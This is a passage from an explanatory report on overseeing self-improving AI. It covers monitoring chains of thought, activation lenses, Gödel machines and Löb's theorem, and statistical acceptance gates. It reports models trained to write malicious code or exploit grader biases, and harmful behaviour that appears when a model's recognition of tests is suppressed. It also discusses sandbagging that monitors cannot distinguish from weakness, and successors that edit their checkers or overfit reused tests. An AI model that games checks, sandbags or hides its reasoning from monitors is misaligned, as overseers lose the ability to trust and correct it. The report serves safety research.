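When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read some faulty code, the lens's highest-scoring words showed that the model had noticed the bug. The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens picked up "secretly" and "trick" in one that wrote malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one that exploited its graders' biases. The lens can also show that a model recognises a test. When the researchers suppressed the activations for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes behaved in harmful ways that it had not shown before.

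This is progress for anyone supervising a model that writes little. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with the two misbehaving models, so they could recognise the significant words. A list containing "trick" might equally come from a model reading about card games. To use the lens as a verifier, a developer would need to know how often it raises false alarms and misses real plans when nobody knows the model's faults in advance.

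The lens can't rule out a bad plan. The researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also doesn't describe most of what a model represents.

Training can change these internal signals as well. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens even without an interruption, and the model behaved better. When the researchers removed the corresponding activations, most of the improvement disappeared, so the words reflected activity that influenced the model's behavior. Still, the lens is most trustworthy when training doesn't use it, because rewarding a model for good lens readings might produce good readings without good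 behavior, just as grading the chain of thought may produce reasoning that only looks good.

### Is readable reasoning worth preserving?

Korbak and colleagues think developers should accept some drawbacks to keep reasoning readable. They recommend that companies measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, a company might return to an earlier version of the model. It might also decide against an architecture that moves reasoning out of the text. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues on grounds of accountability that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

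According to a figure quoted in the discussion of Astra's architecture, running a block of layers twice makes a network perform like one 1.38 times its size. A company that gave this up would need a larger network to match its competitors, and few companies will go without it for long unless the others do too.

Others doubt that the text will stay useful, whatever sacrifices developers make to preserve it. Thezvi expects that monitoring chains of thought will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, if it has any now. Korbak and colleagues themselves call monitorability fragile, and warn that a strict rule against training the reasoning directly could block helpful methods, such as rewarding a model for safe reasoning steps.

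The disagreement is partly about what the written reasoning is for. If a monitor finds a written plan to sabotage a test, that is strong evidence and well worth preserving. A clean chain of thought from a model like Astra is much weaker evidence, because the model can do a good deal without writing and can shape what it writes. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets a suitably high standard by requiring anyone who argues that a system is safe because its reasoning looks harmless to show also that it can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. Astra's 31-minute result in maths doesn't show that Astra could do so, but it makes the possibility harder to rule out. Keeping reasoning readable seems worth a moderate sacrifice for the problems it reveals, provided nobody treats the absence of visible problems as proof of safety.

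### When the system designs its successor's training

A self-improving system could make its successor's reasoning harder to read without any intention to hide it. Suppose people ask an agent to make training cheaper while keeping benchmark scores the same. The agent could shorten the reasoning to save computing time, use recurrent depth to reduce the number of weights, and train on text from existing models because it is cheaper than text from people. All three changes would pass the acceptance gate, since benchmark scores don't measure how much a monitor can still detect.

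An opaque system is also hard to supervise when its job is to improve AI. Deleting a database leaves obvious traces, but a poor choice of training data looks the same whether the agent was careless, incapable or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI makes this point about AI safety research, where a monitor that sees only actions can't reliably tell a weak attempt from a lack of ability. Written reasoning is most valuable in such cases, and human review of the finished work is a poor substitute. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor in some tests, is also the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

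OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well aligned. It has not said where the limit is. For a self-improving system, the acceptance gate would have to include this limit, along with an outside check that uses a monitor from a different model family. The gate should compare each successor with a fixed early version as well as its parent, because small permitted losses can add up over generations, as they can with SEAL's tolerance. Such a gate would sometimes reject a successor that was better at everything else.

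## What can be proved about a system that rewrites itself?

A gate that compares each successor with an early version can check only measured behaviour, whereas a proof could also cover behaviour that nobody has measured, including how a successor will choose its own successors. In over twenty years of work on this idea, researchers have found designs that work in theory, and precise reasons why a system can't prove everything it would need to.

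### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about itself. The machine has four parts:

- a problem solver, which acts in the world and can start out as any ordinary learning program
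- a utility function, which expresses the goal as a number
- a set of axioms that describe the machine, its surroundings and its goal
- a proof searcher, which runs alongside the problem solver and looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the machine should make it

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

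Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E stands for the average over what might happen. Before a rewrite, the searcher must prove that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but further searching would lead to 125 after costs. The inequality is then false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which follows almost immediately, states that if the axioms are consistent (free of contradictions), any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for another one.

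Schmidhuber calls such rewrites "globally optimal", but they are optimal only compared with what the machine would otherwise have found, given its axioms and remaining time. A far better rewrite may exist that its search would never reach.

The same rule protects the goal. The machine may replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one.

### What the axioms take for granted

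Some axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others limit how the environment may respond, for example by listing the probability distributions from which the machine's inputs might come. The rest specify the rewards, the resources that computing uses, and the initial contents of memory, and include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.

Consistent axioms can still be false. If a robot's axioms include a battery life of ten hours but the battery lasts only six, the robot may correctly prove from them that a rewrite is worthwhile, even though the rewrite will leave it stranded.

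An observation that conflicts with the axioms can do even more damage. The machine can turn the current contents of its memory, including sensor readings, into theorems. If the axioms predict one reading with certainty and a different one arrives, the machine has a contradiction. In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets it prove anything, including that a ruinous rewrite is worth making. Using probabilities reduces this danger, because a surprising reading doesn't contradict a prediction that was only 99% certain. Schmidhuber thinks a realistic machine would need probabilities anyway, since all physical hardware makes errors. Its theorems would then hold only with some probability.

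### Useful rewrites that go unproved

Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. The statement that a rewrite would be an improvement may be one of them, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove.

Time is probably the tighter limit. The initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives long programs a much smaller share of its time than short ones. If there are 10 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps a second, the machine would need over 3,000 years to run one step of that program. A better searcher would help, but the machine would first have to prove that switching to it was worthwhile.

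Many improvements in AI also rest on experiments. A researcher may find that a new mix of training data produces better models, but nobody could derive this from axioms about chips and arithmetic. The benefit of a modest rewrite is easier to prove. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the small effort of making the change even if nobody can calculate the exact reward.

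The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on test scores instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later project by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, also relies on test scores.

### Löb's theorem

A rewrite can look obviously safe and still be unprovable if it creates another machine that acts on proofs. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of deduction, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and read the arrow → as "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

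If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts T believes this for every statement φ, but T can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. The proof follows.

1. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ".
2. If T proves L, it also proves "□L → φ", because the two are equivalent. T can establish this fact about itself.
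3. If T proves L, it can also check that proof, so it proves □L. T can establish this too.
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □L → □φ.
5. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 4, this gives □L → φ.
6. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By checking this proof, T also proves □L.
7. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to "T never proves 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

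### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply this to an agent much like the Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component may suggest another action, with a proof in T that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof, and takes the default if the proof is invalid or missing. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that the agent never does worse than its default.

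Suppose the component now suggests installing a successor with the same design and an equally good default. The successor might be much better at finding proofs. Write Safe(a) for "action a is at least as good as the default". The agent tries to reason like this:

1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action a other than the default only if T proves Safe(a). The agent can prove this by reading the code.
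2. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "T proves Safe(a)" to "Safe(a)".
3. It therefore needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe.
5. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove that every action is safe, including the terrible ones.

The agent therefore can't approve the successor merely because the successor acts on proofs in T, even though the agent does too. People can approve it because they reason outside T and assume that its theorems are true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle.

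The agent can still check any particular proof it sees, despite this obstacle. It can also prove facts about the successor that don't depend on trusting proofs, such as a limit on the successor's memory use. It might prove an action safe directly if it could predict exactly what the successor would do, but a successor worth building will do things the agent hasn't thought of.

People can avoid this problem by installing a fixed proof checker outside the system and assuming that T is sound, so the system never has to prove it. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of research, prefers work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the rest of the system becomes very powerful. This approach gives up complete self-modification, but most working systems already do without it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, couldn't change how its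 program scored it.

### Chains of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways around the obstacle. In the simplest, each successor uses a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because the axioms added at each step apply only to the theory below. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites its descendant uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

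An agent that started at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ could make a million rewrites, which might be plenty in practice. But each successor can prove less than its parent, so the system loses some mathematical ability with each rewrite. Mathematicians can define theories beyond every finite level of the chain, but any descending path from them still ends after finitely many steps.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had two other proposals that keep the successors equally strong:

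- Conditional trust. Each theory vouches for the next one unless a certain number encodes a proof that set theory is contradictory. If set theory is consistent, the condition never fails and the chain never ends. But the agent's theory can't be allowed to prove this, and it wrongly proves that the condition fails somewhere. The agent would therefore believe that set theory is contradictory.
- A hidden counter. The theory contains an unspecified number κ. When a successor proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, its parent may conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps. People outside can see that κ may be as large as they like, so the plan is safe for any number of steps. It's unclear what κ would mean to the agent.

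Fallenstein and Soares prefer a chain in which each theory proves the next one sound for only a limited class of statements. These statements say that a computer-checkable property holds at every moment, such as "at no time has the system destroyed the world". All the theories in such a chain can be sound, and an agent that uses them can justify rewrites for ever. The restriction is necessary because the theories in an endless chain cannot all be sound if each proves the next one sound for every statement.

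### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes a different failure. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the task to a successor in exactly the same position. If it waits, the successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. The agent concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it can wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. A series of AI systems could postpone a costly security audit for the same reason.

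An agent that uses ordinary ZFC avoids this because of the Löbian obstacle. It can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle mustn't bring the paradox back.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that the paradox leaves much to solve. The argument moves from each agent to its successor but never reaches an agent that has to act. If the chain of successors must end, for instance because the universe is finite, some agent will press the button.

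The commenter is right about the logic, but the fix is simple. If the task has a deadline at step 100, the agent at that step can't leave it to a later version. Discounting, or valuing later rewards less, also works. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%, pressing the button now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9. But designers have to build the deadline or the discount into the goal before the system starts rewriting itself.

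### Replacing proofs with probabilities

A system might avoid Löb's theorem by trusting its successor almost completely rather than completely. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues built a theory that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, which it can estimate to within any margin above zero. Fallenstein and Soares report that this theory runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems. An agent that is nearly certain a later one will act can still put off acting itself.

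Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the probabilities of mathematical statements like market prices. A program keeps revising them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the program comes to rely on its later probabilities. Assuming it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement about 90% or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reliance is approximate and can turn out to be wrong.

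This makes self-trust coherent, but it doesn't provide a usable acceptance gate. The result holds in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow for real use. Logical induction also only assigns probabilities, so a designer would still have to specify how the system decides whether to install a successor.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

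Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs behave that way and others don't.

No method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print "DELETE", because such a method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To test whether a program P stops, we could hide P's output and add a last line that prints "DELETE". The new program prints the word if and only if P stops, so the method would tell us whether P stops.

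The theorem doesn't imply that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe. It rules out only a single method that works for all programs, including those written to be baffling. A self-improving system doesn't have to consider all programs. It can accept only successors that come with a proof, which can be checked mechanically, and reject the rest. This rule can be sound, though it will reject some safe successors that have no proof.

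Developers can also design a system so that the proof is easy. Suppose all of an agent's output passes through a ten-line filter that blocks the word "DELETE". A proof about those ten lines applies whatever the agent does, and it still holds after any rewrite of the agent, as long as the new version can't alter or bypass the filter.

Schmidhuber similarly argues that even if his machine could prove only trivial improvements, as the most extreme reading of Rice's theorem implies, many results that computer scientists value are trivial in that sense. The theorem also concerns infinite sets of cases, while only a limited number of events occur in a real machine's lifetime. Someone could in principle check every state of a machine with limited memory, but even one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so a system's size is often a bigger barrier than Rice's theorem.

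### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative guarantees for powerful AI systems, such as an upper limit on the probability of serious harm. It argues that tests alone can't provide them, because testers may miss a failure and the world may change after the tests. A guarantee needs three components:

- a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of the AI system's outputs
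- a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen, in terms of the world model
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or limits the probability that it doesn't

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates C programs into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave the same as the original and to have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. With a proof that the program meets both requirements, a developer could accept the new code without reading it.

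The paper ranks the options for each component. World models range from none, through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, to models with a formal link to the laws of physics. Verifiers are rated from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Standard tests are at level 2, and automated attempts to fool the system are at level 4. Level 9 requires a limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed, and level 10 adds a proof that people can read.

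### When the world model is wrong

The world may be too complicated for an accurate model. The paper replies that the guarantee can take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property that someone has proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance of no errors is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. To guarantee a 99% chance over 10,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. Someone also has to know the error rate, and it may rise after a rewrite because the new version may act in situations that the model describes badly.

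The paper also points out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge those assumptions. This is a good reason to write a world model down, even if the resulting guarantee is weak.

The paper also argues, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs good predictions only for the plan it has chosen, while a safety proof must cover everything that could go wrong. The planner's model of the world may also be hidden in its weights, where nobody can inspect it.

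People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests specifying a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the system to be safe for all of it. The range must be wide enough to include what people actually do, but if it is too wide, the proof fails. For example, nobody could prove a moving car safe around pedestrians who might jump in front of it at any moment.

Because some errors will remain, the paper recommends monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a simple backup ready. A self-driving car can't switch off its controller on a motorway, so the backup must be able to stop the car safely. The guarantee can also cover a fixed period, after which the system shuts down unless it passes verification again. For a self-improving system, it would make sense to end that period at every rewrite, and to keep the monitor and the backup where the system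 can't change them.

### Proofs about large networks

Many neural networks contain units that are either on or off for a given input. Just 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A verifier can rule out many combinations at once, but the leading models are vastly larger. The paper acknowledges that strong guarantees take a lot of work even for simple properties of ordinary software.

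The paper's main reply is that AI systems could do most of the proof work. A prover trained only on mathematics and computer science would know little about the outside world and could do little harm there. Events since 2024 support part of this. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with Lean proofs on a scale that would have been hard to imagine when the paper appeared. But a prover that is good at proving mathematical statements may still fail on a claim about a model with billions of weights. Bastounis and colleagues' result also means that no program can faithfully translate every vaguely worded safety rule into a formal one.

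The paper also suggests ways to avoid proving anything about the network. If the verifier can check each output, as with the translated C program, it doesn't matter that the network is opaque. Alternatively, researchers could extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that they can verify. Checking outputs works well for code but badly for advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next.

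The choice between these approaches matters more for a self-improving system than for most others. A proof about particular weights no longer applies once the system changes them, so every rewrite needs a new proof, while the method for checking outputs can stay the same. According to the paper, verification should take less work once good specifications and tools exist, which is much more plausible for outputs than for weights.

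So far the proposal is mainly useful for narrow components. The paper's near-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and machines that provably reject logins without the right credentials. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra based on tests and monitoring, which wouldn't count as a strong guarantee on the paper's scale.

### A limit on what a successor can solve

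A system's power also depends on what people allow it to do. In October 2026, Lu proved a theorem about which tasks a successor could solve that its predecessor couldn't. The theorem holds however good the successor is at searching for answers.

In Lu's framework, each version of a system has permissions and a checker. The permissions determine which records it may submit, such as a finished program that changes only certain lines, and the checker decides which answers to accept. Every version S has two sets of tasks:

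- its native reach L(S), the tasks for which some answer can pass under its default permissions
- its closure frontier F(S), the tasks for which some answer can pass under any permissions that the rules allow

Let S′ be the successor of S. The containment theorem is that L(S′) lies entirely within F(S) if two conditions hold:

1. The rules already allowed S to submit every record that S′ may submit by default.
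2. Whenever the checker for S′ would accept some answer to a task with a given record, the checker for S would also accept some answer to that task with the same record.

To prove this, we start with any task in L(S′), for which some record leads the new checker to accept an answer. By condition 1, the old version could have submitted that record, and by condition 2, the old checker would have accepted some answer with it. The task was therefore already in F(S).

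If a successor's native reach includes a task outside the old frontier, at least one of the conditions must have failed. Auditors can look for wider permissions or a more lenient checker. They can't infer such an expansion from a higher benchmark score, because the successor may just have become faster at finding solutions that were always allowed.

### The program-repair experiment

Lu's repair agent shows the difference. It works on programs with eight inputs, each 0 or 1. Each program combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one output remains. This takes seven operations, each an AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such programs, and each solves a different task.

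Blind search tries the candidates in a fixed order, so it needed an average of (2,187 + 1) / 2 = 1,094 calls to the checker. Feedback cut the average to 10.42 calls, with a maximum of 35, because the agent skips candidates that fail on an input that has already exposed a mistake. The correct program never fails on a genuine counterexample, so the agent can't skip it and every task stays solvable.

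Expanding the agent's permissions had a different effect and raised the number of solvable tasks from 3⁴ = 81 to 3⁷ = 2,187. The old rules let the agent change only the four operations that read the inputs directly, and the other three stayed as AND. The new rules let it change all seven.

One of the newly solvable tasks is to output 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. For the input 11110000, the correct output is 1, but the second half of the program receives only zeros, and AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into 0. Under the old rules, the last operation is an AND, so the program outputs 0 whatever the agent does with the operations it may change. Better search or more training couldn't have solved this task. With the new permission, the agent can change the last operation to OR.

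The theorem could help a developer decide which updates need the closest review. Changes that only improve the search stay within the old frontier, while changes to permissions or to the checker may not. But the old frontier may already be so large that a successor could become far more dangerous without leaving it, for example if the agent is allowed to edit any file and the checker is an ordinary test suite. The theorem covers which tasks have acceptable answers, not side effects.

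The experiment is also much simpler than real software. It used plain search procedures with no neural network, and the checker tested every possible input, which is infeasible for most real programs. Lu discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped to develop and check the proofs. This is little cause for concern with the containment theorem, because a reader can check the argument in a minute.

### Which rewrites break which guarantees

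All these guarantees depend on something that a self-improving system might change. The table gives an example for each.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | A self-modification that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine: each rewrite is better than continuing to search | The axioms are consistent and describe the hardware, environment and utility function correctly | The system moves to hardware that behaves differently from its axioms |
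| Proof-checking agent: it never does worse than its default action | The theorems of T are true, and the agent checks every proof | The system adds the axiom "whatever I prove is true", which lets it prove anything |
| Descending chain: each parent can approve its successor | The first theory is sound, and each successor uses the next weaker one | The successor keeps its parent's theory, or a system that started at T₇ attempts an eighth rewrite |
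| Fallenstein and Soares' endless chain: a checkable harm never happens | The theories are sound, and a computer can check the property at each moment | The system adopts an open-ended goal, such as pressing a button eventually |
| Proof-only gate: every successor has the specified property | The checker is correct, and the specification states the right property | The system edits the checker or weakens the specification |
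| Guaranteed-safe AI: the probability of harm stays below a limit | The world model covers every relevant effect, and the proof applies to the current version | The system gains network access that the world model leaves out, or changes its weights without a new proof |
| Counterexample feedback: search is faster and the same tasks stay solvable | The checker is exact, and every counterexample is genuine | The system installs a checker that returns false counterexamples, so the search may skip the correct program |
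| Lu's containment theorem: the successor's native reach stays within the old frontier | The successor's default records were already allowed, and its checker is no more lenient | The system widens its editing permissions or loosens its checker |

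## When do test results stop predicting how the next version behaves?

Few self-improving systems come with proofs, so most acceptance gates rely on test scores. A score on a sample of tasks predicts a version's performance on other tasks only under certain conditions. A self-improvement loop that runs long enough tends to break those conditions, even if every test item is sound and the system did not help write the test.

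### Many chances to accept a useless change

Suppose a gate accepts 5% of useless changes by chance. If a system proposes 50 useless changes and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

An error rate of 5% sounds strict for a single decision, but this gate lets through 2.5 of the 50 changes on average.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, using a setting small enough that they knew the right answers. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves and could change only how many slices it cut each area into. In each of 40 rounds, it proposed a new number of slices and compared it with the current one on eight randomly drawn curves. Under a rule that accepted every change that did better on those eight, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. The count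 includes changes that made no difference.

The same thing happens with language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, using two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems. When the gate accepted every update with a higher validation score, on average 45.59% of the accepted updates were no better than the versions they replaced.

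### An error budget that shrinks

Developers can fix the total risk in advance and spend it gradually. Let δ be the chance they will tolerate of ever accepting a useless change, say 5%. On attempt k, the gate may make a false acceptance with a probability of at most

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for the first K attempts add up to δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which stays below δ however long the loop runs. The chance of at least one false acceptance is never more than the sum of the chances for each attempt, so it is at most 5%, even if the attempts aren't independent of each other.

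A stricter gate needs more evidence to accept a good change. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is large enough for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. The table uses a gain of 5 percentage points and an 80% chance of accepting it, so μ = 0.05 and β = 0.2.

| Attempt | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Comparisons that are enough |
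|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 8,100 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 13,100 |
| 50 | 0.002% | 16,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 23,100 |

The thousandth attempt needs less than three times as many comparisons as the first, but even the first needs many. With 500 comparisons, one for each task in SWE-bench Verified, the formula guarantees an 80% chance of acceptance only for gains of about 20 points or more. Better tests need fewer comparisons, but a gate with a small test set and a strict budget may still reject nearly everything. It would then make no false acceptances, but the system would stop improving.

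### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues use such a budget in their Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence:

1. The system proposes changes and can try them out on development data as often as it likes.
2. It selects one candidate. The candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the rule for stopping the test are then frozen.
3. The gate reserves its error allowance before it sees any results, so a crash or restart can't give the system a free attempt.
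4. The gate compares the two versions on newly sampled items and accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough.
5. The next proposal starts from whichever version won.

One way to measure the evidence is to simulate a series of bets. The gate starts with a balance of 1 and bets a fixed fraction λ of the current balance on each comparison. If X is the candidate's score minus the current version's score on an item, the balance is multiplied by 1 + λX. When the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the balance after every item and accept the candidate as soon as the balance reaches 1/α.

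With λ = 1/2, each item that only the candidate gets right multiplies the money by 1.5. Passing the gate takes 40 units on the first attempt, or ten such wins in a row, and 51,000 units on the 50th, or 27 wins in a row.

If these conditions hold and the system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change is a real improvement in the chosen score. Developers who change the score need a new argument, because certificates issued under the old score don't apply to the new one.

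A certificate also covers only what the gate tested. Suppose a system lowers its learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) and the resulting model scores higher. That model's certificate doesn't show that the lower rate will produce better models next time. To show that, the gate would have to compare many fresh training runs under each setting, which takes far more computation. This matters when a system changes its own improver, because the benefit is supposed to appear in later versions.

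Wu and colleagues have little evidence from real training so far. In an image-recognition run with two attempts, the gate accepted the first candidate and rejected the second. The run shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

Lu sets similar conditions for selecting a successor. The error budget must hold given everything that has happened so far in the run, and each decision needs fresh tests of both versions on the same items. Lu also requires an allowance for the difference between the test and deployment. Suppose a successor scores 4 points higher than the current version, with a margin of error of 2 points, and moving to deployment could shift the comparison by up to 3 points. The successor might then be 1 point worse in deployment, so the gate should reject it. Someone has to justify the 3-point allowance independently,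 because it can't be estimated from the test scores.

### Allowing a small share of mistakes

A budget for even one false acceptance is demanding, so Gao and colleagues limit the share of accepted updates that are bad. Their gate, TRUST, has a total budget q. By default it charges an equal part of q to each round, and the permitted chance of a false acceptance in that round is

α = charge × (updates accepted so far + 1)

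Suppose the expected share of bad updates among those accepted is limited to 10% over ten rounds, with 1 percentage point allotted to each round. The first test can have a 1% chance of accepting a bad update. After four updates have been accepted, the next test can have a 5% chance, because one bad update among five is a smaller share than one bad update alone. Each round adds at most 1 point to the expected share, so the total stays within 10%.

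A language model can adjust the charges to give promising candidates an easier test, provided that it does so before the gate receives the new results and the charges never add up to more than the budget. If the model judges candidates badly, it wastes the budget on weak ones, but the limit still holds.

Across the tests, TRUST reduced the average share of inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78%. It also reduced the largest drop from an earlier peak, averaged over the settings, from about 5 percentage points to 0.05. TRUST had the highest average final gain of the gates tested, at 24.84 points, so caution didn't lower performance in these tests.

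The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. It covers only updates that reduce performance by at least a set amount, so many smaller losses could still add up, as they could with SEAL. It also depends on an assumption about reused test items.

### Using the same test again

Suppose a test has n items, each marked right or wrong, and developers want the scores of k candidates all to be accurate with 95% probability. If they fix the candidates before anyone sees a score, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

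√(ln(2k / 0.05) / (2n))

With a 500-item test, the margin of error is about 6 points for one candidate and 10 points for 1,000 candidates. It grows slowly because k, the number of candidates, is inside a logarithm, which makes reusing a test seem to add little error.

The bound fails once candidates depend on earlier scores. Suppose the test has 500 yes/no questions, and an agent that knows none of the answers submits 1,000 sheets of random guesses. After seeing each sheet's score, it reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%. It then answers each question with the majority answer across all the sheets. The combined sheet scores about 87% on the test, but the agent still gets 50% on new questions. The random sheets' scores were probably all within 10 points of their true accuracy, while the combined sheet's score is off by 37.

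An agent can do a milder version of this without trying to cheat. If it keeps every edit that raises its score, it collects edits that happen to suit the particular items in the test.

The bound fails because the agent could have submitted many more candidates than it did. If the gate returns only "accept" or "reject", and each result can change the next proposal, there are about a million possible candidates over 20 rounds. The test must be accurate for all of them to guarantee an accurate score for the one the agent submits. With 500 items, the margin of error is then 13 points after 20 rounds and 20 points after 50. These are worst cases, but they explain why even SEAL's one-bit results can't keep a hidden test reliable for ever.

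Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder method, from 2015, limits what the agent learns. It announces a new best score only if a candidate beats the old one by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With steps of 5 points, the best score can rise from 50% to 100% at most ten times, so even 1,000 attempts bring at most ten pieces of news. Counting the possible candidates again gives these margins:

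| What the agent learns from 1,000 attempts | Margin with 500 items | Margin with 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 10 points | 1 point |
| Only improvements of 5 points or more | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Accept or reject each time | 83 points | 8 points |

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the same year, compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out test. If the two roughly agree, the method returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts the request against a limit. Developers can check a very large number of candidates this way, as long as few of them show a difference. Both methods give a valid margin of error even when candidates depend on earlier results, but developers still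 need a large test set or must eventually replace it.

TRUST requires more evidence when a test item has probably appeared before. If developers set the correction to 4 points and half the items in the pool have already been used, a candidate must overcome an extra 2 points on the next draw. The guarantee holds only if the real bias from reuse is no more than 4 points. If the bias is larger, the gate will accept too many bad updates without any sign that something is wrong.

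Wu and colleagues show that new random draws from an old pool can validly certify a frozen candidate's accuracy on that pool. But a candidate that has memorised the pool is more accurate on it, so the certificate can be valid even when the model does no better elsewhere.

### Models that become too flexible

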